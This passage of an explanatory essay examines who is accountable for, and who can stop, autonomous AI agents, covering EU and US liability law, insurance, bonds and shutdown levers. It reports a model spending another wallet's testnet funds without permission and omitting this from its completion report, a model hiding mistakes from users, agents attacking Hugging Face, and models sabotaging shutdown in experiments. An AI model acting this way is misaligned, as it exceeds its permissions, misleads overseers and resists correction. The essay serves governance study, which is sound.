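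The official account changed as more records came out. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's visits to three other government sites as "entirely normal". The later timeline in Information Age includes an unsuccessful attempt to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

McMullen concludes from the Medicare case that governments need their own records and shouldn't have to rely on the company whose agent was involved. This is sensible, but such records would not have been enough. A log on the portal's server could have shown unusual requests if somebody had checked it, but it probably would not have shown that an AI agent had made them or what its task was.

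The second incident took place on 26 June. OpenAI had asked a research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and to place smart contracts on Sepolia, the Ethereum test network. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it might find. The model paid the network's fees from someone else's wallet, then reported that the task was complete without saying where the funds had come from.

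OpenAI discovered this on 25 September while reviewing earlier model activity, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*. The financial harm was negligible because test currency has no market value and the wallet lost only the fees.

| | Medicare portal | Test wallet |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 19 June | 26 June |
| OpenAI found out | By 12 August, at most 54 days later | 25 September, 91 days later |
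| OpenAI told others | Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event | A public report on 15 October, 111 days after the event |

The wallet payment was on a public blockchain from the start. It had a valid signature, but nobody could have told from the ledger that the signer had no permission. The model's own report would not have helped either, and a chained log of such reports would have contained the same omission.

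OpenAI's more detailed records were much more informative. They showed investigators the model's written reasoning about whether it was allowed to use the money, which concluded that it was. This reasoning may not fully explain the action. An audit log should therefore come from the software that carries out an agent's actions, not from the agent's own summary. The Paypers mentions another case, disclosed in September, in which a GPT-5.6 Sol model put instructions into its task summaries to hide mistakes from users.

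OpenAI already had the evidence in both cases but took weeks or months to find it. It also conceded, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), that some early signals could have led to a faster response to the July attack on Hugging Face. A company that deleted such logs after 90 days would have lost the wallet evidence the day before OpenAI found it.

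The Paypers reports that OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring for this kind of behaviour to all traffic. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that, for customers' agents, the system reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, but that it can also miss problems and flag legitimate work.

The two cases do not show how well the actions of agents without a central operator could be reconstructed. Nobody has a comparable set of incidents for those agents, and these two are public because OpenAI searched its records and reported what it found. A wallet's owner might see a theft on the public ledger within minutes, while a break-in by an agent on a private computer might never be discovered.

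Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct events from records that the operator doesn't control. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. If an agent has no operator, investigators may have to rely mostly on records kept by the sites it visits and the firms it pays.

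## Who is answerable when an agent causes harm?

Suppose everyone agrees, after an investigation, that the traveller ended up with the £290 suite because the specialist agent followed an instruction hidden in a web page. It would still be unclear who should refund the money, partly because "responsible" can mean at least four things.

The specialist agent *caused* the booking. Whoever hid the instruction deserves the *blame*, because they meant to mislead. The company that ran the specialist owes an *explanation*, since it has the logs and decided how much its agent would rely on text from web pages. *Compensation* could come from that company or from someone who did nothing wrong, such as a card company that refunds disputed payments.

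An agent can cause harm and give an explanation for it, but the explanation can leave out a great deal, as it did when a model spent from a stranger's test wallet. It is doubtful that an agent can deserve blame, and under current law it can't owe anyone compensation.

### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

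1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns while it runs changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it well enough.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what the machine does as a result.

Most current agents don't retrain their models as they work, but their memories change. Spore.fun's Adam and Eve showed that this can be enough to make identical programs behave differently, so the second step is plausible for agents.

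The first step is weaker. Someone who releases a tiger in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but they are responsible for the bite because they knew it might bite somebody. Similarly, a person who gives money and a sales job to a program known to make things up has taken a foreseeable risk. This shows only that the person was reckless, not that they lied to a customer. If the agent had completed a thousand honest sales before its first lie, the person may not even have been reckless. Then there may be nobody to blame, though somebody may still owe compensation. A manufacturer that took every reasonable care can still have to pay a customer burned by its faulty kettle.

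The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, described another way responsibility can disappear. In the *problem of many hands*, so many people contribute to a decision that no single person seems responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied this to computers in the 1990s and added three more obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it.

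Matthias's responsibility gap can arise even if one person built and ran the machine, because it may do something that person didn't expect. In the problem of many hands, the contributors may have had enough control together, but each had only part of it. Better records help with this second problem by showing who contributed what, but they don't help much if nobody expected what the machine did.

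### Does accountability evaporate?

Hu and Rong extend the problem of many hands to the six layers of a decentralised system, with the agent at the top. They argue that whoever supplies a layer has a legitimate reason not to answer for the layers above it. A cable company carries encrypted traffic that it can't read, and an internet provider forwards data without inspecting it. The computers that confirm blockchain entries, known as *validators*, process transactions regardless of their purpose. The owner of a rented machine can't see what is running in its TEE, and the TEE's manufacturer can't access it remotely. The agent makes the decisions, but nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" across the layers.

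On Ethereum, whoever assembles a block can leave transactions out, so Hu and Rong go too far when they write that a validator who refused particular transactions would break the blockchain's rules and face economic penalties. Many block builders left transactions out after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, in August 2022. The transactions still went through because other validators accepted them. A validator therefore has a choice, but refusing a transaction may not stop it.

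Hu and Rong also ask how machine owners can be accountable for behaviour they cannot observe. The law often holds people accountable for such behaviour. Employers, for example, answer for what employees do at work out of their sight. A person who rents out sealed computing also knows in advance that they can't look inside. It may still be unwise to make them pay for whatever happens there, because they would have to turn away strangers or charge every customer for the risk, including a hospital that uses a TEE to protect patient records.

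The larger problem is that the layer-by-layer argument leaves out most of the people closely connected to the agent. Someone usually wrote it, launched it, funded it or profited from it. Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, and the team at Phala built Spore.fun and had a kill switch. Hu and Rong mention designers and economic participants among those who share responsibility, but their argument mainly shows that infrastructure companies are poor candidates for it and doesn't rule out better ones.

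The argument is much stronger if the deployer is anonymous or the agent has changed a great deal since launch. Qu and colleagues point out that as an agent produces offspring and alters its strategy, it becomes harder to trace a harmful act to a particular author in a way a court would accept.

### A fraud with no known deployer

Suppose an agent on an open marketplace sells the traveller a prepaid hotel voucher for $400 in stablecoins. The hotel has never heard of the agent, and the voucher is worthless. The agent runs an open-weight model in a TEE. Its public identity is a key and an address, and nobody knows who launched it.

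| Whom the traveller might pursue | Connection with the fraud | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Launched the agent and probably chose its goal | Nobody knows who they are |
| The author of the agent program | Wrote the code that the agent runs | Other people may use the same code honestly |
| The model's developer | Trained the model that wrote the false offer | The same, and it had no dealings with the deployer |
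| The owner of the machine | Rented out the computing | Could not see what the agent was doing |
| The marketplace | Listed the offer | Liability depends on what it knew, promised or controlled |
| Whoever receives the profits | Has the traveller's money | The ledger shows only addresses |

Ordinary laws on fraud, contracts, negligence and defective products apply to the people behind autonomous agents. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Otsuka and colleagues claim that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, which may be true of laws written specifically for agents.

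*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the European Union's product liability rules and expressly includes software. DataGuidance's *EU*, a news summary of the directive, notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

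The traveller's claim under the directive would fail even if the deployer appeared in court and admitted responsibility. The directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover the loss of $400 to a dishonest seller, so the traveller would have to rely on national fraud or contract law.

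If the traveller had instead downloaded a defective agent from the marketplace and it had erased their holiday photographs, the agent's manufacturer would be liable. If the traveller couldn't identify the manufacturer or any other liable business in the EU, they could ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that failed to do so within a month would itself be liable. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace, broadly if an ordinary consumer would have thought that the marketplace, or someone under its control, was supplying the product.

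Several other rules would help a victim of an anonymous developer once there is someone to sue. The three-year limit for starting a claim doesn't begin until the victim knows, or should know, who is liable, although the right to compensation normally expires after ten years. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. If there is nobody to sue, the directive allows but doesn't require a country to pay victims from a compensation scheme, preferably one that uses no public money.

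The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an agent program is exempt. A company that gives away an open-weight model as part of its business may not be, because the directive covers commercial supply whether or not the customer pays. A business that builds a volunteer's code into its own product is liable for the whole product, including the volunteer's mistakes.

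The directive may also reward a developer for giving up control. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control or from a lack of safety updates that it could have supplied. Being able to supply updates also counts as control over the software. So a developer who keeps an update key may be liable for a fault that appears a year later, while one who has destroyed the key can argue that the fault arose after release. The traveller could reply that the agent was defective from the start, since it could change its behaviour and nobody could correct it. The directive partly supports this reply, because courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective.

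Otsuka and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act classifies risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. The Act does impose duties on those who provide and deploy AI systems, and authorities can fine them for violations, but the fine would not go to the traveller. A violation could still help someone with a product liability claim, because a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

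**Autonomy as a defence in California.** The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that others were partly at fault.

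The law firm Baker Botts thinks the law makes explicit what courts were likely to conclude anyway, and cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In that 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own misleading statements.

AB 316 would prevent the deployer from telling the court that the agent invented the voucher by itself. But the deployer could still say that nobody could have foreseen it, which is Matthias's argument in legal form. The law also doesn't create a new right to compensation, so the traveller would need another legal claim and a defendant.

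People can sometimes sue without knowing the defendant's name. In *D'Aloia v. Persons Unknown* (2022), the English High Court let the victim of an alleged cryptocurrency fraud sue people he couldn't name and deliver the court papers partly by sending a token to their wallets. The traveller could start a case this way, but the lawyers would cost far more than the $400 voucher.

### Three blockchain cases

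Courts have not yet developed a body of law on agents that nobody admits to running. The nearest precedents concern the *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), a group whose members hold tokens and vote on what its smart contracts should do. Despite being called autonomous, a DAO usually depends on human decisions.

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission accused a DAO of illegally offering cryptocurrency trades with borrowed money. The founders had first run the trading software through a company and then passed control to the token holders. The regulator served its lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum, and also served the founders as token holders. In December 2022, a federal judge in California accepted this method of service and ruled that the regulator could sue the DAO as an *unincorporated association*,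 a group of people acting together without forming a company. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay a penalty of $643,542 and shut down its website.

This applies fairly well to an agent whose token holders vote on its goals, since people can't avoid the law just by replacing a company with a vote. It applies poorly to an agent that has a wallet but no members, because there would be no association to sue. The judgment was also entered by default, so no defendant challenged the regulator's case. It did not make each token holder personally liable for the penalty.

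*Samuels v. Lido DAO* went further towards personal liability. Andrew Samuels bought tokens issued by Lido, which pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards, and lost money when he sold them. He claimed that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. In November 2024, another federal judge in California ruled that he had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. The case could continue against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, three investment firms that had allegedly helped run Lido. The judge dismissed the claims against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not adequately allege that it was a partner.

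The ruling concerned only whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether they were true. Still, it suggests that investors who help to run an agent as a business could be liable for its debts. Funding alone would probably not be enough, so Marc Andreessen's $50,000 would not make him a partner in Truth Terminal unless he also helped to run it as a business.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, six users challenged the sanctions on Tornado Cash, and a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in November 2024. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block property in which a foreign person or group had an interest. The court held that some of Tornado Cash's smart contracts were not property, because no one could alter or remove them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

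The ruling doesn't put code without an owner beyond the law, because the court interpreted only one sanctions statute and did not decide whether people who write or use such code are liable for the harm it does. Most agents also differ from those contracts because somebody owns the machine they run on, somebody may hold an update key, and the money in their wallets is easier to treat as property than code that anyone can use.

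Together, the three rulings cover people who vote, manage or invest jointly. The voucher agent may have only one deployer, who has left no trace, and none of the rulings would help the traveller find that deployer.

### Liability for deployers and beneficiaries

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discussed these problems with lawyers, former officials and technologists. Its *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports that some participants doubted whether existing law could cope with the full range of harms. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, which is hard to determine when several agents and companies have contributed to the result. The group saw value in assigning responsibility beforehand, for example through *strict liability*, which doesn't require proof of fault. Each company would then know which risks it had to control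 or insure against.

Strict liability gives a deployer a reason to be careful, but less so if victims seldom find the deployer. Let $H$ be the harm and $p$ the chance that a victim can identify the deployer and collect. For the deployer to bear the full cost on average, the damages $D$ must satisfy:

$$pD = H \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \frac{H}{p}$$

If one victim in ten wins damages, the award for a $400 fraud would have to be $4,000 for the deployer to pay the full loss on average. Even that wouldn't be enough if the deployer had only $1,000 to lose, because they would pay an average of $100 per fraud. A court might also refuse to award ten times the loss, especially against someone who had done nothing wrong.

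Another approach is to raise $p$ by making more people liable. Qu and colleagues would preserve liability for anyone who materially enables or benefits from an agent's deployment, especially if it lacks mandatory safeguards. This would make it harder to profit from an agent while staying hidden, since someone has to receive the profits. But read literally, "benefits" would cover both a person who holds ten dollars' worth of the agent's tokens and the owner of the machine it rents. A fairer rule might make passive beneficiaries return what they received, and reserve full liability for people who launched the agent or helped to run it.

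Liability also affects who develops and uses agents. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, platforms that bear the risk will restrict what agents can do and demand strict identification, while customers who bear it will be slow to adopt agents. Qu and colleagues accept that liability may discourage law-abiding developers without deterring anonymous ones. A strict rule could therefore increase the share of agents controlled by people who ignore it.

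### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance would compensate victims when a deployer can't pay. Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, propose requirements that vary with an agent's risk. High-risk agents, such as those used in healthcare, would need insurance, registration as a legal entity and frequent audits. Moderate-risk agents would need insurance and periodic audits, while insurance for minimal-risk agents would be optional. They also suggest consumer policies, which might cover a large payment that a personal assistant made outside its limits. They expect premiums to be lower for safer agents. The proposal is conceptual, and they acknowledge that it is untested.

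Suppose one sale in 1,000 leads to a $400 claim. The expected cost is 40 cents a sale, and the insurer would add something for its expenses. That looks affordable if claims are more or less independent. An insurer covering 10,000 agents that each make 1,000 sales a year would expect 10,000 claims a year, or about 27 a day. But if all the agents use the same model and someone discovers a hidden instruction that works on it, the insurer could receive 10,000 claims in one day, worth $4 million. The insurer also has little experience with agents from which to estimate that risk.

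Motor insurance offers a model for compensating victims when the deployer is unknown. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, funded by a levy on insurers. A similar fund for agents would fit the EU directive's preference for privately financed schemes. But cars have number plates, and the police can stop a car without one, whereas an anonymous agent could go uninsured unless marketplaces and customers refused to deal with it. Honest deployers would then pay, through the levy, for fraud committed with uninsured agents.

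A *bond* doesn't require anyone to know who the deployer is. The agent locks a sum of money in a smart contract, and victims can claim from it. If the bond is $B$ and each fraudulent sale brings in $400, a dishonest agent makes a profit after $n$ sales if:

$$400n > B$$

An agent that posts a $5,000 bond comes out ahead once it sells its thirteenth worthless voucher. The bond would work better if the marketplace also held back payments until guests had checked in, or kept the value of unused vouchers below $5,000. The bond would also burden honest agents. If the money could otherwise earn 5% a year, locking it up costs $250 a year, or nearly $5 a week. That would take about 15% of the $32 weekly margin of the self-supporting agent in the earlier example, assuming it could raise $5,000 at all.

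Somebody also has to decide which claims are valid, because a smart contract can't check with the hotel. Chaffer and colleagues suggest using independent verifiers, chosen for their reputation, and having a smart contract carry out their decision. They say this would eliminate disputes over the facts, since the blockchain would hold a complete record of the agent's inputs and outputs. Although that record would show that the agent issued a voucher, it wouldn't show whether the hotel had agreed to honour it.

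### An agent that can be sued

Qu and colleagues raise the possibility of giving a self-sovereign agent a limited legal personality, similar to that of a company. Their reason is that a court order needs a target that can hold assets and bear duties, and the humans behind an agent may have disappeared. Victims could sue the agent, and courts could fine it or order it to stop doing something. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond. None of this would imply that the agent had human-like rights.

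They also warn that full legal personality could let people avoid liability by deliberately leaving an agent to pay for harm from which they profit. A deployer might keep only $50 in the voucher agent's wallet and transfer anything above that to themselves each night. A traveller who won $400 in court would then collect at most $50, and the deployer would say that the agent owed the rest.

The danger is greater if developers take part of an agent's surplus, as Qu and colleagues expect, because less would be left for a court to seize. Qu and colleagues therefore recommend that courts be able to freeze or seize the agent's funds, but that people who enable or benefit from the agent also remain liable.

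Chaffer and colleagues are less clear about this. They describe legal entities for AI that would shift responsibility from developers and operators to the AI system, which is what Qu and colleagues fear. But they also call the implications "worrisome", do not endorse immediate adoption, and say that developers and operators should be accountable first. If developers remain fully liable, the new legal entity adds little except another source of compensation, but if they don't, the victim may be worse off.

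The case for legal personality is strongest when an agent has substantial assets and nobody can find a human behind it. The original Spore.fun agent, with about $114,000 in its wallet, would be such a case if its developers were unknown. But the law may be able to reach that money without treating the agent as a person. Admiralty law lets a claimant bring a case against a ship, and a court can seize and sell the ship even if its owner never appears. A similar action against a wallet would let the traveller claim against the agent's funds without protecting the deployer from liability.

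Either way, someone has to be able to move the money. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze them at a particular address, so a court could order the issuer to freeze the traveller's $400 if the agent still had it. Ether has no issuer that could do this, so if the agent had exchanged the stablecoins for Ether and only the agent had the key, the traveller could win the case but nobody could carry out the order.

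## Who can stop an agent that has no single operator?

The agent that sold the traveller a worthless hotel voucher can keep selling them while lawyers look for its deployer. Protecting later customers requires override power, the practical ability to change or stop the agent against resistance. A court order alone doesn't provide it. Hu and Rong borrow a distinction from the political scientist Stephen Krasner between authority, a recognised right to act, and control, which can exist without any such right. A judge may have authority over the voucher agent but no way to stop it. A thief who has stolen the agent's update key does have control.

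Even if nobody has override power alone, several parties acting together may still be able to stop the agent.

### The same agent in two places

Hu and Rong list six properties that add to an agent's infrastructural hardness, or resistance to intervention. Suppose the deployer first runs the voucher agent on a commercial cloud, then moves the same program and model into a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a marketplace of independently owned machines that takes payment through a blockchain.

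| Property | Commercial cloud | Protected hardware paid through a blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the computing | One company's data centres | Perhaps one machine at a time, but many owners could supply the next |
| Control of the keys | The deployer has them | Only the agent has them, if the TEE works as intended |
| Power to change the rules | The cloud company can change its terms | Many participants have to agree |
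| Source of money | The deployer's account, which the company can close | The agent's own wallet, until it is empty |
| Changes to the code | The deployer can replace it at any time | Nobody can change it, unless the deployer kept an update key |
| Effect of earlier choices | Small, since the deployer can start again | Large, since a deployer who left out an off switch may be unable to add one |

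A cloud company can end an agent it hosts by closing one account, but the owner of a machine on the marketplace may only be able to interrupt the agent.

Hu and Rong don't combine the six properties into a score, and a weakness in one can outweigh strength in the rest. They describe Spore.fun's agents as close to maximally sovereign and write that even the developers could not terminate them after launch. But their earlier study recorded a kill switch, so establishing how hard an agent is to stop requires checking who holds which keys and what those people can do, as well as reading a description of the design.

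### When copies appear faster than they disappear

Qu and colleagues argue that a family of agents can survive the loss of individual members if new copies appear faster than others remove old ones:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

The left side counts only copies that start working, not failed attempts. Suppose a family has ten members. Each produces a working copy every ten days on average, or 0.10 a day, and hosts remove 8% of the copies a day. The expected size of the family after 30 days is:

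$$10 \times (1 + 0.10 - 0.08)^{30} \approx 18$$

If the hosts removed 12% a day instead, the expected size would fall to between five and six.

A small family can die out by bad luck even if it meets the condition. If copies appear and disappear independently at the first pair of rates, the chance that a family of ten eventually dies out is $(0.08/0.10)^{10}$, or about 11%. For a family that starts with one agent, it is 80%.

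The rates are unlikely to stay constant. Eighteen copies, each running a model continuously at $1 an hour, would cost about $3,000 a week, and if they all sold the same thing, they would compete for the same customers. Hosts may also get better at recognising the copies, or the copies may adapt to the hosts' methods.

The assumption of independence is even less realistic. If all 18 copies use one wallet or one company's model, a single decision can stop them all at once, even while their number is growing. Defenders therefore don't have to stop each copy separately if they can find something that all the copies need.

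### The suppliers an agent needs

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that a model's output has no effect until a conventional program carries it out. Anyone who can revoke the program's password, close its account or cut its connection can therefore stop it, whatever the model writes.

Models don't reliably comply with shutdown instructions. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial. In a separate benchmark with realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%.

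Agents can also stop too readily. In another case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. It would be safer to stop agents with controls that they can neither disable nor hand over. When an agent has no single operator, its suppliers have many of these controls.

**Model providers.** A company that hosts a model can close the account of an agent using it, usually under the company's terms of service. A government can also intervene, as on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and finished restoring access on 1 July. The withdrawal would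 have cut off any agent that relied on those models, but it also cut off law-abiding customers. The government cited national security and export controls but did not publish the order or its exact legal basis. A similar order would not affect the voucher agent, which runs its own copy of an open-weight model.

**Computing hosts.** Whoever owns the computer an agent runs on can switch it off, normally under the rental contract or a court order. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes this as relatively straightforward in a data centre, but much harder once a system has spread to personal computers.

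The July attack on Hugging Face shows the difference between stopping an agent and blocking what it does. Hugging Face blocked the intrusion without knowing where it came from, using its own defences rather than any law about AI. But OpenAI, the only company that could switch the agents off, did not trace the attack to them until four days later.

The voucher agent's host can't see inside the TEE, so to be sure of stopping the right program, it might have to stop every protected program on the machine, including one that a hospital needs. Checking customers' identities before renting to them would do less damage. *Technical Requirements* suggests such checks for cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms. The checks would do more to slow the creation of new copies than to stop existing ones, and they would exclude some people with good reasons to remain anonymous.

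**Hardware makers.** The maker of a TEE can't log in to it, because the TEE is designed to keep everyone out. But attestation depends on the maker vouching for the processor, and the maker could stop doing so. The agent could keep running, but customers who required attestation would stop dealing with it. If its keys were available only to a machine that passed attestation, it might also be unable to restart after an interruption.

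Other users of the same processor would also lose their assurance. The legal basis for ordering this is doubtful in the United States, where Perez finds no AI-specific measure that authorizes anyone to halt a running system. Perez proposes an emergency power to order stops at the infrastructure level.

**Stablecoin issuers and exchanges.** An issuer may be able to freeze the stablecoins in the agent's wallet, and an exchange can refuse to convert the agent's money. Either might act on a court order or to comply with sanctions. The closest precedent is Tornado Cash. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) cites research which found that US sanctions sharply reduced Tornado Cash's use because intermediaries complied, although its smart contracts kept working.

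An agent is more vulnerable than those contracts because it has to pay for computing. If the voucher agent had paid its host two weeks in advance and somebody then froze all its money, it would stop within those two weeks unless it found new funds. The freeze would also block money it owed to honest suppliers or to buyers awaiting refunds.

**Domain and platform operators.** A domain operator can disable an agent's web address, and a platform can suspend the agent's account or remove its listing under the platform's rules. Courts can also order a website to close. One did so in the Ooki DAO case, but the order was against the DAO, not the company behind its web address.

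An agent whose listing is removed from a marketplace would keep running but might no longer find enough customers to pay its bills. Removing one listing does little harm to anyone else, while disabling the whole marketplace's address would also cut off its honest sellers.

### Who would act, and when?

Each supplier may expect another to deal with the problem. Perez describes how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Anyone could have pressed that button without permission or expertise, but the voucher agent's host might not know about the fraud, and the marketplace that received the complaints might not know which machine the agent was using.

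Perez also examined about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, using two language models to classify each one independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. The missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of fraud and other informational or economic harms, and mostly the technical means in cases involving agentic systems. The database covers only reported incidents, so it can't show how often people stop AI systems in general.

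New laws have done little to fill either gap so far. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping. None fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system could restart.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm or come too late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that switching off the original system may not undo its effects if people or other systems have already acted on its output. If an honest booking agent stops after paying for a room but before sending the guest's name, the traveller may arrive to find no reservation. An orderly shutdown would complete or cancel unfinished bookings, but the voucher agent could harm another victim with every extra hour it runs.

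### Does the law still have a hold?

Hu, Rong and Tay (2025), in *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?*, name four ways in which law loses its grip on decentralised agents:

- **Jurisdiction:** the agents work across borders, so no country's law fully covers them.
- **Technology:** their design resists outside control.
- **Enforcement:** punishing the people who launched an agent may not stop it.
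- **Accountability:** an agent is not a legal person and has no legal duties.

If an agent can't be sued, that is an obstacle to compensation but not to a shutdown, because a computer can be unplugged without a lawsuit. The technical difficulty of a shutdown varies with the agent's hardness. Jurisdiction is a more general problem. Hu and Rong point out that Bitcoin mining moved to other countries after China banned it in 2021. An agent could probably move more easily than a warehouse of mining machines, though it would still need a host willing to accept it.

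The evidence for the enforcement problem is Tornado Cash, a service that kept running after a Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev in 2024 to more than five years in prison for money laundering. Hu and Rong call this an *incapacitation gap*, in which the authorities can identify a responsible person but that person can't change the system. They distinguish it from an *accountability gap*, in which the authorities can't identify anyone responsible.

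Tornado Cash is an imperfect model for an AI agent, however, because it has no computing bill of its own. Its users pay the fee each time they run one of its contracts.

Hu and Rong argue that rules addressed to people fail if nobody is responsible or the responsible person has lost control, and that this can happen even if each layer is only partly decentralised. But the sanctions on Tornado Cash were also rules addressed to people, and they worked through the intermediaries who complied. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong also suggest that an agent's need for funding, computing and coordination could give regulators leverage.

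A supplier's power to stop an agent depends on how easily the agent can replace that supplier. A single irreplaceable supplier can stop an agent that is decentralised in every other respect. If an agent can choose among a hundred interchangeable hosts, it can keep running even when 99 of them refuse it.

Qu and colleagues think central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't prevent them, because they expect agents to have options such as spreading their work across providers or countries. They add that even a few such agents could do disproportionate damage, as early malware did.

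How much this matters depends on the harm. If each dishonest agent takes $400 from each of ten people a day, ten agents take $40,000 a day, while 10,000 take $40 million. Making such agents rare would prevent most of the harm. But if one agent could disable a country's hospitals, limiting the number to ten would be much less reassuring.

### Banning agents or banning their release

Ball thinks a full ban on self-sovereign agents would probably make matters worse. An agent that can't earn money lawfully still has to pay for computing, so a ban could push it into crime. He compares this with the War on Drugs, which he thinks worsened the problems of the drug trade. He would let lawful agents work, but blacklist criminal ones and freeze their assets. He would also restrict some activities to agents with a responsible human, so that a self-sovereign agent couldn't, for example, buy up the houses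 on his street and bulldoze them.

His argument applies only to agents that could survive a ban. Some might turn to fraud after losing their lawful customers, but others would run out of money first. Qu and colleagues also expect good safety training to make an agent less likely to choose crime, though they don't think it guarantees this. Nobody yet has evidence of how a population of self-sovereign agents would respond to a ban.

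For now, the known agents depend on suppliers that the authorities can identify. Truth Terminal needed X, and Spore.fun's agents needed both X and Phala. A government could require such suppliers to refuse agents that cannot be reliably shut down, without having to find and punish every agent.

It could also prohibit people from deliberately releasing an agent that nobody can stop. This would avoid part of Ball's objection, because the penalty would fall on the person who released the agent, and agents already in operation could continue lawful work. Ball thinks deliberate release may one day be a crime. The EU AI Act already requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or similar procedure. An unstoppable agent in that category could hardly comply, but one that sells hotel vouchers would probably not count as high-risk.

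A ban would deter established companies more than anonymous developers or people who release agents out of conviction. Qu and colleagues also note a commercial motive for releasing such agents, since an agent that doesn't depend on one platform is less likely to lose its income if that platform suspends an account.

The law would need to define release carefully. Someone who launches an agent, gives it a wallet and destroys the only update key has clearly released it. It is harder to classify a developer who publishes the software for doing this but never runs it, or a company that meant to keep control and lost the key.

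## What keeps an agent's conduct ethical when no one company controls it?

Stopping an agent is a last resort, and it usually happens after the agent has harmed someone. The rest of the time, people depend on how the agent behaves on its own. A smart contract executes its code, but a language model has tendencies that come from several sources, and different people can change them.

### Where an agent's values come from

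*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word *values* for the influences built into an agent that shape and limit its behaviour, without implying that the agent holds moral beliefs. On a company's service, these influences come from the developer's training and the operator's instructions. The user's requests and the company's monitoring also affect what the agent does.

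The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. After this, the model can write both honest and fraudulent hotel offers. The developer then trains it further by rewarding helpful answers and refusals of harmful requests, which makes the model much less likely to write a fraudulent offer, though it is still able to.

The operator then adds written instructions, such as "never sell a voucher that the hotel has not confirmed", which the software gives the model every time it runs. The user's request sets the task. Monitoring can block a bad action, and the developer can use it to find what to correct in the next round of training, but monitoring itself doesn't change the model.

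| Influence | A company hosts the model | Open weights on an independent host |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Only the developer can change it | Anyone with a copy can train the model further |
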